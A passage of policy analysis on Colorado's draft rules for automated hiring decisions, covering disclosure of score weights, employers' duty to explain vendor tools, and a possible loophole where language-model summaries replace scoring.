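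A notice can also show how much humans contributed to a decision. In the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a candidate learns from one sample disclosure that the software's score counted equally with the interviewers' scores. Applicants in New York learn less than this about employers A and B. The draft also required employers to disclose a candidate's own score if it was a principal reason for the rejection. The candidate could not verify the stated weights, but a regulator could compare them with the employer's records.

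The requirement to explain might push some employers to drop their tools. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions* points out that, under the August draft, an employer that couldn't explain how the software influenced a decision would have broken the disclosure rule. An employer whose vendor won't provide that information would have to change vendors, stop scoring people or find a use the law doesn't cover.

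Colorado's Act excludes tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or present information for human review. An employer could replace a scoring tool with a language model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, and a manager could decide from the paragraphs. If the model tends to leave out part-time work, applicants with caring responsibilities might do worse, but there would be no scores to compare across groups. The exclusion from covered decisions applies only if the system makes no inference that materially influences the outcome, so the state could argue that a slanted summary contains such an inference. To prove it, the state would need the summaries, the original applications and a way to measure the slant. An employer that thinks it is exempt may have kept neither the summaries nor the applications.
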